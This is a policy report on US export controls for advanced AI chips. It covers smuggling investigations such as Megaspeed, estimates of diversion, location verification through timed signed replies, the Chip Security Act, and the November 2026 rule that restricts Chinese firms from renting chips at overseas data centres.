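*Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values the 917 servers at more than $100 million, or more than $109,000 each. A server usually holds eight chips, and eight H100s alone would cost about $200,000. So unless the true total is well above $100 million, many of these servers probably held fewer chips or cheaper ones. The charges concern what the companies told their suppliers and what the later buyers should have suspected, so convictions wouldn't prove where the servers ended up.

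### Megaspeed

The best-documented official investigation is into Megaspeed, the cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026. As of 24 November, Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

The two governments give the same account of the main events. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 24 June BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

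Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025 into several companies it suspected of making false declarations about servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June inspection. The two governments had therefore investigated the same company separately for four months.

The companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone to a third country, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. They couldn't tell from Singaporean records alone, so they asked the other countries involved, including the United States, for information. They were particularly interested in Super Micro, which had supplied servers. The ministry says that the company gave limited cooperation and that repeated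 requests to American officials since July 2025 have produced little. The Americans may have been protecting their own case against people at Super Micro, though neither government has given that as the reason.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offence over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, and gave her a warning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

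Malaysia began looking into the same question 21 months after Singapore opened its investigation. Its customs check in November 2026 concerned chips imported by Megaspeed's local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). At that point, the public still didn't know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

It is also unclear how many chips are at issue. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, but the company is alleged to have funnelled more than $7.5 billion of chips to Chinese firms. Both figures can be accurate only if Megaspeed made other purchases or the smaller figure is a considerable underestimate. At CSIS's price, $4.8 billion would buy about 192,000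 H100s, or fewer if it paid for complete servers.

Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations, and someone independent checks them against Nvidia's sales records, the census could settle much of the case. But it would not show whether Chinese customers had been renting the chips.

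The blacklisting adds little evidence, since BIS cited only a risk of diversion. One of the other six companies on the list, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to news reports that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

The listing came 17 months after BIS inspected Megaspeed. Senior House Democrats have asked for records on whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry. EconoTimes notes that the Justice Department's public statement didn't allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

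### How many chips in total?

The best-known estimate is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security. The study estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is nearly three times the 50,000 H100s that the 2025 framework would have allowed a typical middle-tier country over three years.

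Nobody keeps a register of smuggled chips, so any such estimate relies on evidence from journalists, investigators and online sellers. Its weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that goes undetected, which is the main reason the range is so wide. The total is twice the number of chips seen if investigators notice half of all smuggled chips, but twenty times that number if they notice only one in twenty.

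The Super Micro case gives some reason to doubt the low end of the range. At $25,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy 100,000 H100s. If half of the money paid for other server parts, and only half of the remaining chips moved in 2024, that scheme alone would still account for 25,000 chips, two and a half times the low estimate. This assumes that the prosecutors are right about the value and that most of the servers arrived.

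Trade statistics can mislead anyone trying to improve on these figures. Nvidia bills many customers through Singapore, which American politicians have cited as a sign of smuggling. But Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, AsiaOne reports. The other sales billed there involved no shipment into the country, so counting them all as possible leakage would greatly overstate the amount smuggled.

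Smuggling may no longer be the largest source of restricted chips for Chinese buyers. EconoTimes reports that, according to US records, more than 879,000 AI chips have been approved for China, over six times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. The approved chips may never arrive, and they may be less powerful than the smuggled ones. But if the sales go through, stopping all smuggling could reduce China's supply by less than refusing licences would.

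### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

For about a year, some companies were unsure whether they needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese-owned firms outside China. The headquarters test had required one since 2023, but the 2025 framework moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework.

This left compliance staff unsure whether a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still required a licence. If the framework had replaced the 2023 text, and they could ignore the framework, there might be no requirement left. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies had obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries they had set up in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, in some cases assuming that US controls didn't apply.

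On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that the administration had in effect removed all restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Two days later, BIS published guidance saying that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for these sales. The word "continue" reflected BIS's position that the requirement had applied without interruption since November 2023.

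According to Tech Times, Bloomberg then reported that officials had spent the week arguing over whether their own policy had opened a loophole. They also disagreed about whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times describes a gap of nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about 12 months after the May 2025 announcement.

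BIS has the better legal argument. An agency doesn't repeal a regulation by announcing that it won't enforce it, and the framework's worldwide licence requirement covered Chinese subsidiaries. A seller therefore needed a licence under either the framework or the earlier rule. But BIS told companies to disregard the framework without saying clearly that the earlier rule was back in force, and it left that unexplained for a year.

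The confusion could make past sales hard to punish. A criminal conviction for an export violation generally requires a wilful breach, and a seller could plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rules. But BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and Tech Times argues that companies could be liable for sales as far back as November 2023. The framework's formal repeal in November 2026 removed the source of the confusion for new sales.

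The subsidiaries were in countries where most buyers needed no licence, and the episode involved no forged documents or hidden warehouses. Sorting those countries into tiers would therefore have helped only if the rules had also required sellers to check who owned the buyer.

### Do tiers reduce leakage?

A cap on a middle-tier country reduces the number of chips that can leak from it. The number diverted is

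chips diverted = chips imported × leakage rate

so if the leakage rate stays the same, cutting imports by three quarters also cuts diversion by three quarters.

Suppose a country would import 200,000 H100-equivalents over three years without a cap, and that smugglers would divert 5% of them. BIS then imposes the 2025 framework's basic cap of 50,000. All of these figures except the cap are invented.

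| Case | Imports | Leakage rate | Chips diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Cap, same leakage rate | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 |
| Cap, leakage rate doubles | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Cap, leakage rate quadruples | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| No cap, better enforcement halves leakage | 200,000 | 2.5% | 5,000 |

The cap reduces diversions unless the leakage rate rises at least fourfold. If the rate stays at 5%, the cap prevents 7,500 diversions but denies lawful users 142,500 chips, or 19 for every diversion prevented. Halving the leakage rate through better enforcement would prevent 5,000 diversions without denying lawful users any chips, but it requires funding and competent inspectors.

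A cap's advantage over enforcement is that it limits losses even when officials don't know how many chips are leaking. If the true leak rate were 50%, the uncapped country would lose 100,000 chips, but the capped one couldn't lose more than 50,000 even if smugglers took everything. This only works if the cap covers all imports. The framework's cap didn't, because it exempted small orders, and shell companies could have used that exemption.

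A cap on a country's chip imports will probably change the leakage rate, because it changes local prices. Suppose that an H100 costs $25,000 from an authorised seller and sells for $40,000 on the black market in China, and that smuggling it there costs $5,000. A dealer in an uncapped country makes $10,000 by diverting it. If a cap makes chips so scarce that local companies will pay $35,000, a dealer in the capped country who already has a chip can make the same $10,000 by selling it locally, without risking prison for smuggling, so the cap makes diversion to China less attractive.

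But the higher price also attracts chips from countries with no cap. A German dealer who can buy H100s for $25,000 has a reason to sell them in Poland for $35,000, and there is no customs border between the two countries. The buyers may be respectable companies that want more chips than the cap allows. Their purchases would still undermine the cap and create a black market that smugglers serving China could also use.

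The United States can also make smuggling less profitable by allowing legal chip sales to China. If licences are easy to get and a Chinese company can buy an H200 legally with a 25% charge, it won't pay a smuggler much more than that for the same chip. Smugglers would then concentrate on newer chips that remain banned. But legal sales also give Chinese buyers computing power that the controls were meant to deny them, so reducing smuggling is a good reason to allow these sales only if the older chips matter much less than the newer ones.

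A smuggler who can't get enough chips in one country can try another. The framework put well over a hundred countries in its middle tier, and at 50,000 H100s each, their combined caps would have exceeded five million. That is many times the highest estimates of smuggling in 2024, so the caps would have restrained smugglers only if most of these countries were hard to smuggle chips through. Many would have been, because a country that buys almost no chips can't order thousands without attracting attention.

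The largest source, the United States, had no cap. It has far more chips than any other country, and both American cases with guilty pleas concern goods smuggled out of it. Caps on other countries, such as Malaysia, do not stop dealers in the United States from smuggling chips abroad.

The caps would probably have worked better against a buyer as large as Megaspeed. If it bought the equivalent of 192,000 H100s, it would have needed almost the entire basic allocations of four countries, or validated end user status, which requires vetting. BIS planned to publish how much of each country's allocation it had licensed, so Singaporean companies unable to get chips would have had a reason to complain and figures to support their complaints. Under the rules that applied, Megaspeed needed no licence in Singapore unless its ultimate parent was in a restricted country, and BIS had to investigate to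 find out about its purchases.

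## Can a government check where exported chips are?

The US government knows most about an AI chip before it ships, and less at every step after that. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside, and that a "complicated and vast" supply chain had leaks. A lorry can easily carry a two-tonne system, and BIS has no routine way to see where the lorry goes.

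### Following a chip after the sale

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 4,000 GB300s for a data centre in Johor. The seller needs a licence, so BIS starts with fairly complete information about the order.

| Stage | What BIS can learn | Who supplies it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Buyer, owner, quantity, address, intended use | The exporter, mostly repeating the buyer | The buyer can lie |
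| Customs record | Description, value, recipient | The exporter, or a foreign customs service | Chips that never enter the US may leave no American record |
| Delivery | Shipping documents | Carriers and agents | The crates can leave again the next day |
| Installation | Serial numbers in the racks | The operator, or an inspector | A visit covers a single day |
| Resale | Whatever the owner reports | The owner | A dishonest owner reports nothing |
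| Scrapping | A disposal record | The owner or a recycler | A "broken" chip may be running elsewhere |

Customs checks are weaker than they look. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and if a contractor builds them into servers in Malaysia, BIS has to ask Taiwan and Malaysia for their customs records. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

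Investigators can more easily track a shipment they already suspect. US authorities have secretly placed location trackers in some shipments at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker shows where the chips are only until somebody unpacks them or finds the device. It can help expose a smuggling ring, but BIS can't use it to check whether 4,000 chips are still in Johor a year later.

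Public records sometimes reveal the later stages of a chip's route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. This method doesn't require inspectors or permission from the country concerned, but it finds chips only after they have been diverted, and only if the diversion left records.

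### Inspectors and the countries that admit them

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary confessions by companies, and end-use checks to look for diversion. In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer, either before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the business is genuine, or after shipment, to see whether the goods are there.

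Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". Congress gave the agency about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover all dual-use exports. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be worth about $11 billion at an H100 price of $25,000. In 2023, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have grown since then, but the number of chips has grown too.

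Inspectors don't have to look at every chip, though. If 2% of the chips in a large data centre are missing, and an inspector checks 150 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

One short visit could therefore reveal a fairly small theft, as long as the inspector picks the serial numbers and the operator can't prepare. With two weeks' notice, a dishonest operator could bring the missing servers back or invent a repair to explain the gaps.

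American officials also need the host government's consent to visit, so they can't enter a building in Johor unless Malaysia agrees. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions for it. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. The policy puts pressure on a company that wants to keep buying American goods and on a government that wants to keep the company, but much less on a shell company that already has its chips and plans to close.

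### What sellers and operators have to do

BIS gets most of its information from companies, so it requires them to collect it. Under the November 2026 rule, the seller in the Johor example has to find out who owns the buyer, and in some cases who will use the data centre. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that a data centre's customers may now matter as much to compliance as where its hardware goes. It also notes that the rule does not specify how officials will measure whether enforcement is succeeding.

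Each company mostly knows only its own customer, so every firm between Nvidia and the final user can honestly check the next one without anyone checking the whole chain. Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips went.

US export rules weaken a seller's incentive to avoid asking questions. They treat a seller as having "knowledge" if it was aware of a high probability that something was true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. But proving that a sales manager ignored warning signs takes much longer than checking a form, and a competitor that asks fewer questions can win orders in the meantime.

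Reporting duties, such as the twice-yearly reports in the 2025 framework, give BIS more concrete information to check. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would extend reporting to what happens after a sale. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version would have required exporters to tell officials about credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. This duty is useful only if exporters come across such evidence, which is one reason the bill also required technical checks.

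### Chip registries

The register in Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would make a chip's last recorded owner responsible for it. If an inspector found a chip missing from a data center in Johor, BIS could ask that owner to produce it. Without a register, the owner can say it sold the chip to another firm, which may no longer exist.

A registry also lets officials check companies' claims against each other and against electricity use. If two data centres report the same serial number, at least one report is wrong. If a company reports 4,000 GB300s, which use 2.5 kilowatts each, its site should draw about 10 megawatts when they are all fully busy. If the site has never drawn more than 4 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or not there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable now for coarse detection, and adds that infrared images can reveal the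 heat of an undeclared data centre. Neither method can distinguish AI work from other computing, such as weather modelling.

A registry by itself contains only what people enter. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends pairing a central registry with a way to verify roughly where chips are.

### Timing a chip's replies

The leading method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

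The signal has to go there and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance is half the reply time multiplied by the speed of light:

distance ≤ (300 km per ms × reply time) ÷ 2 = 150 km × reply time in ms

If the trusted server is in Singapore and the chip replies in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km, which is consistent with Johor. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 13 milliseconds even with a perfect connection. Someone who tampers with the chip's software can delay the reply and make the chip appear farther away, but can't make it appear closer.

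Real connections are slower than this limit, because light in an optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond and cables rarely run straight. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 320 km from Singapore, would need at least 3.2 milliseconds to answer a server there over fibre, which proves only that the chip is within 480 km of the server. Every millisecond the chip spends on signing adds another 150 km to the bound. This hardly matters for Johor, but Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server in the city would have to get its answer in about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Border regions therefore need trusted servers very close to the chips, or several servers whose circles overlap.

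A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key is near the server. Whether it is the chip itself depends on how well the chip protects the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security issue, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. For example, a smuggler could put the stolen key in an ordinary computer in Johor and run the chip in Shenzhen.

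Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by physical quirks of the hardware instead of by a stored key. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. That is encouraging, but telling apart a million chips in data centres would be much harder, since even a tiny rate of false matches would produce many mistakes.

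A slow reply proves little, because congestion or a badly routed cable can cause it. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken, switched off, blocked by network security, or in China with its network cable unplugged. If a million tracked chips were abroad and 1% of them stopped replying in a month for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 leads and far too few people to follow them all. Patterns would help BIS decide where to look, since there is much more reason to visit one address where 3,000 chips stopped replying on the same day than to chase 3,000 scattered failures.

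Location checks do not identify who is using a chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The processor would send back the same reply in the same time in either case.

### Which methods are ready

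Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security. In a video inspection, for example, the operator chooses what the camera shows.

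The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. But the simulations can't establish how many smugglers will learn to extract keys. Feldgoise said timed replies have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. The two methods work well together because timed replies cost almost nothing to repeat, and inspectors can see things that a signal can't convey.

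Other researchers broadly agree on which methods are usable. IAPS judged that a software-only version of the timing check was feasible in the near future for under $1 million, and that it would be much harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise. Avellar and Grunewald describe a range of export checks that officials could put in place in about a year. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start physical inspections immediately, but that on-chip location checks would probably need better protection against tampering first. They were considering a well-resourced state trying to cheat on a treaty, which could defeat a method that catches a reseller in Johor.

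A government that wants to know where chips are can act soon, but hardware that reveals who is training a large model is much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that counters built into chips to measure their total work would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

Companies have already deployed some of the technology for locating chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses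 something similar to track its own AI chips and guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. A tool that a customer can switch off is only a starting point for export enforcement, because smugglers, unlike these owners, don't want their chips to be found.

### Objections from chipmakers and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked it to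 confirm this.

Foster has a stake in the matter, but independent experts also told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. The fairest part of the association's complaint is that the technology is "untested", since nobody has run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

Nvidia has also demanded "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A hidden control meant to disable smuggled chips could also let an attacker shut down a hospital's servers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out any requirement for mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under the proposal, companies would prove where their chips are, and the government would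 get no direct channel into the chips.

This answers the objection to the bill as written, but a buyer may still worry about the next one. Foster plans to introduce stricter legislation in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect, which would be hard to distinguish from a kill switch.

China objected in July 2025, when officials summoned Nvidia to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Bloomberg, in *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), reported soon afterwards that American officials were exploring software and physical changes to improve tracking. A timed reply carries no customer data and reveals only a rough area, so it would be a poor spying tool. But Beijing has no reason to trust an American company's description of its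 own firmware. Even if one chip's reply is harmless, replies from every chip in China could together show Washington roughly how much computing power is switched on and where. Independent experts could inspect the code to address the concern about hidden functions, but the replies could still be used to estimate China's total computing power.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which draws on a version the committee approved in June and one the House passed in July. The bill would require businesses to track their chips, a provision that comes from the Chip Security Act, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate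 Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

The bill includes two other chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would push American allies to ban sales of more kinds of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still block several critical tools that suppliers can now sell.

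The value of the tracking requirement depends on details that Congress may leave to the Commerce Department. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 let the department choose among several "chip security mechanisms", including periodic on-site audits, timed replies and a signed statement from the company. A signed statement would fail CSET's test of verifiability, since a smuggler would be willing to sign one. If the department accepts such statements, the act will add paperwork, but the system will still depend on buyers telling the truth.

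In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out two more weaknesses in the March text. First, the text called for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so operators might have time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman is right that surprise matters a great deal, because the sampling calculation above assumes it. Second, the department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, so a bill signed in December 2026 might not affect shipments until December 2027. Negotiators were still working on the act in November and may have changed these details.

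The March text also covered only chips sold to or within foreign countries. A chip that a Texas company buys for use in Texas would not need a location check, though manufacturers might find it simpler to put the feature in every chip. Both American cases with guilty pleas involve chips smuggled out of the United States, so this gap could matter more than the choice between audits and timed replies. Chips already abroad are another gap. A firmware update could add the feature to many of them, but their owners would have to install it.

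### Counting a country or inspecting a site

Tier schemes differ in how much checking they require. A hypothetical country might have 50,000 H100s, with 40,000 in five large data centres and the other 10,000 spread among 400 hospitals, universities and small companies.

A national quota applies to all 50,000 chips. To confirm the total by inspection, officials would have to visit 405 places and keep the count current as chips arrived, broke or left. If the scheme requires licences only for large facilities, they can cover 80% of the computing power by visiting five. They would know nothing about the remaining 10,000 chips, an average of 25 per owner, and a smuggler could collect those. But collecting chips from 400 small owners would be slower and more conspicuous than getting them from one large warehouse.

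The 2025 framework avoided a national count by adding up the chips that BIS had licensed. That total is easy to calculate, but it measures how many chips BIS permitted, rather than how many are in the country. Broken chips stopped counting towards the cap, so an importer could have reported a smuggled chip as scrap, which would have hidden the diversion and made room for a replacement. A quota with such a rule needs proof of destruction, such as the broken chip itself.

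The framework's limits for large cloud companies would have been even harder to verify, because they were percentages of all the chips a company owned. A company that wanted more chips in Malaysia could have raised its limit there by overstating how many it had in Ohio. To check the limit for one country, BIS would have had to audit the company's worldwide inventory.

Reliable location checks would narrow the difference between these designs. If every chip reported its rough position once a week, a computer could calculate a national total in seconds, and officials could visit only the places where the numbers looked wrong. Until then, a small agency could plausibly enforce a scheme that licenses a few large sites. Such a scheme works best where the host government admits inspectors and the inspectors can choose the day of their visit.

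## Can a company that may not buy chips rent them abroad?

A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips can generally rent them abroad. Since November 2026, it has needed a US licence to rent the equivalent of more than about 758 H100s from one data centre.

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 4,000 H100s in Johor and rents them to an AI developer in Beijing. The developer uploads its code and data, trains a model, and downloads the weights. The chips never leave Johor, so an inspector would find every chip in its rack, and a location check would show nothing wrong. The developer gets nearly everything it would get from owning the chips.

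A customer that rents chips pays the operator's profit margin and can lose access at short notice. A weapons laboratory would probably also hesitate to put secret designs on a foreigner's machines. But a company that trains commercial models has much less to hide, and the weights it trains abroad are just as useful in Beijing as weights trained there.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In its view, an export required something controlled to leave the country, such as hardware, software code or technical information. A customer using a distant computer received only the results of its own calculations.

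The opinions mattered little in 2009, when BIS had no AI chip controls. They became much more important after October 2023, when the headquarters test began to require a licence for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy one H100, but it could rent a thousand from another company there without one.

The 2025 framework's conditions on renting to outsiders and reporting customers would have closed part of this gap, but BIS never enforced them. When BIS announced the framework's repeal in May 2025, it also warned that a supplier could need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would train models for Chinese customers to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

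For most of 2026, the rules on remote users were stricter inside China than outside it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions that sellers of H200s to China had to meet, which included customer checks and remote-access safeguards. A Malaysian operator that bought better chips without a licence had no equivalent duty to keep Chinese customers from using them.

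### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody has published a reliable total for Chinese firms' chip rentals abroad. BIS gave no figure when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

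The best evidence comes from companies' spending plans. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) calls overseas renting a "crucial workaround" for Chinese developers and says the data centres are mostly in Southeast Asia. One unnamed source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba had planned to spend more overseas than Tencent.

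These budgets cover both buying and renting, and the sources don't give separate figures. Even if Tencent spent only a tenth of its 30 billion yuan on renting H100s, at an assumed $2 an hour, it could keep about 24,000 of them running all year.

Smaller developers seem to depend on rented chips too. Moonshot warned that losing overseas access could stretch its main release cycle from six months to more than a year. If computing time determines the length of that cycle, the warning implies that at least half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. But Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, and better algorithms or Chinese chips could make up some of the loss.

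Z.AI, another Chinese start-up, was behind schedule on its next flagship model by late November. Reuters attributed the delay to the restrictions, but the rule had been in force for only about a week and gave existing services a 90-day grace period. Either data centres had cut off Chinese customers early, or the delay had other causes as well.

Rental prices are a rough check on these accounts. Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026) reported that prices for the B300, a chip of the GB300's generation, fell after the rule came out, and that Asian data centres with spare capacity were "trying to broker it into the US". This would happen if Chinese customers had been renting a large share of the region's chips. But rental prices also fall when new data centres open or better chips come out, so the drop doesn't measure that share.

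Just before the rule, Chinese companies had rushed to rent chips abroad. Three unnamed people told Reuters that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving overseas capacity and that other companies had contacted data centre operators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Some of the demand in early November was therefore stockpiling, and figures from that month would overstate what Chinese companies normally rent.

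### What the November 2026 rule requires

Nvidia acted slightly earlier than BIS. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). If its revenue was roughly proportional to its chips, a provider with 10,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting about 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the BIS limit.

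The new rule regulates the chips rather than treating the rental of computing power as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely overturn it.

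"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 758 H100s or H200s, 333 B200s, or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a data centre passes the threshold with its third rack. The threshold is less than half of the 1,700 H100s that the 2025 framework would have let any middle-tier company import each year without a licence.

The requirement applies worldwide, so even a Polish company needs a licence if it plans to rent 1,000 H100s to Tencent. The exemption for American buyers in the five newly listed countries does not cover such rentals. Microsoft therefore needs a licence for chips in Johor if it knows the site will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

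Several provisions are meant to stop operators from avoiding the limit:

- **Linked data centres count as one.** Sites are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Later changes of use count.** If a Polish operator buys 2,000 GB300s for a bank, loses the bank as a customer and rents the chips to Alibaba instead, it needs a licence for chips that are already in its building. This applies even if the operator bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export.
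- **Small shares of American content count.** US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a little American content, but an operator can't use that exemption for a foreign-made server with a controlled chip inside.

The second provision matters most, because without it an operator could import chips for a legitimate customer and switch customers a week later. BIS can regulate a chip that stays in place because US export law treats some changes of use within a foreign country as transfers.

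Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should be valuable to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and to Chinese online retailers with customers abroad.

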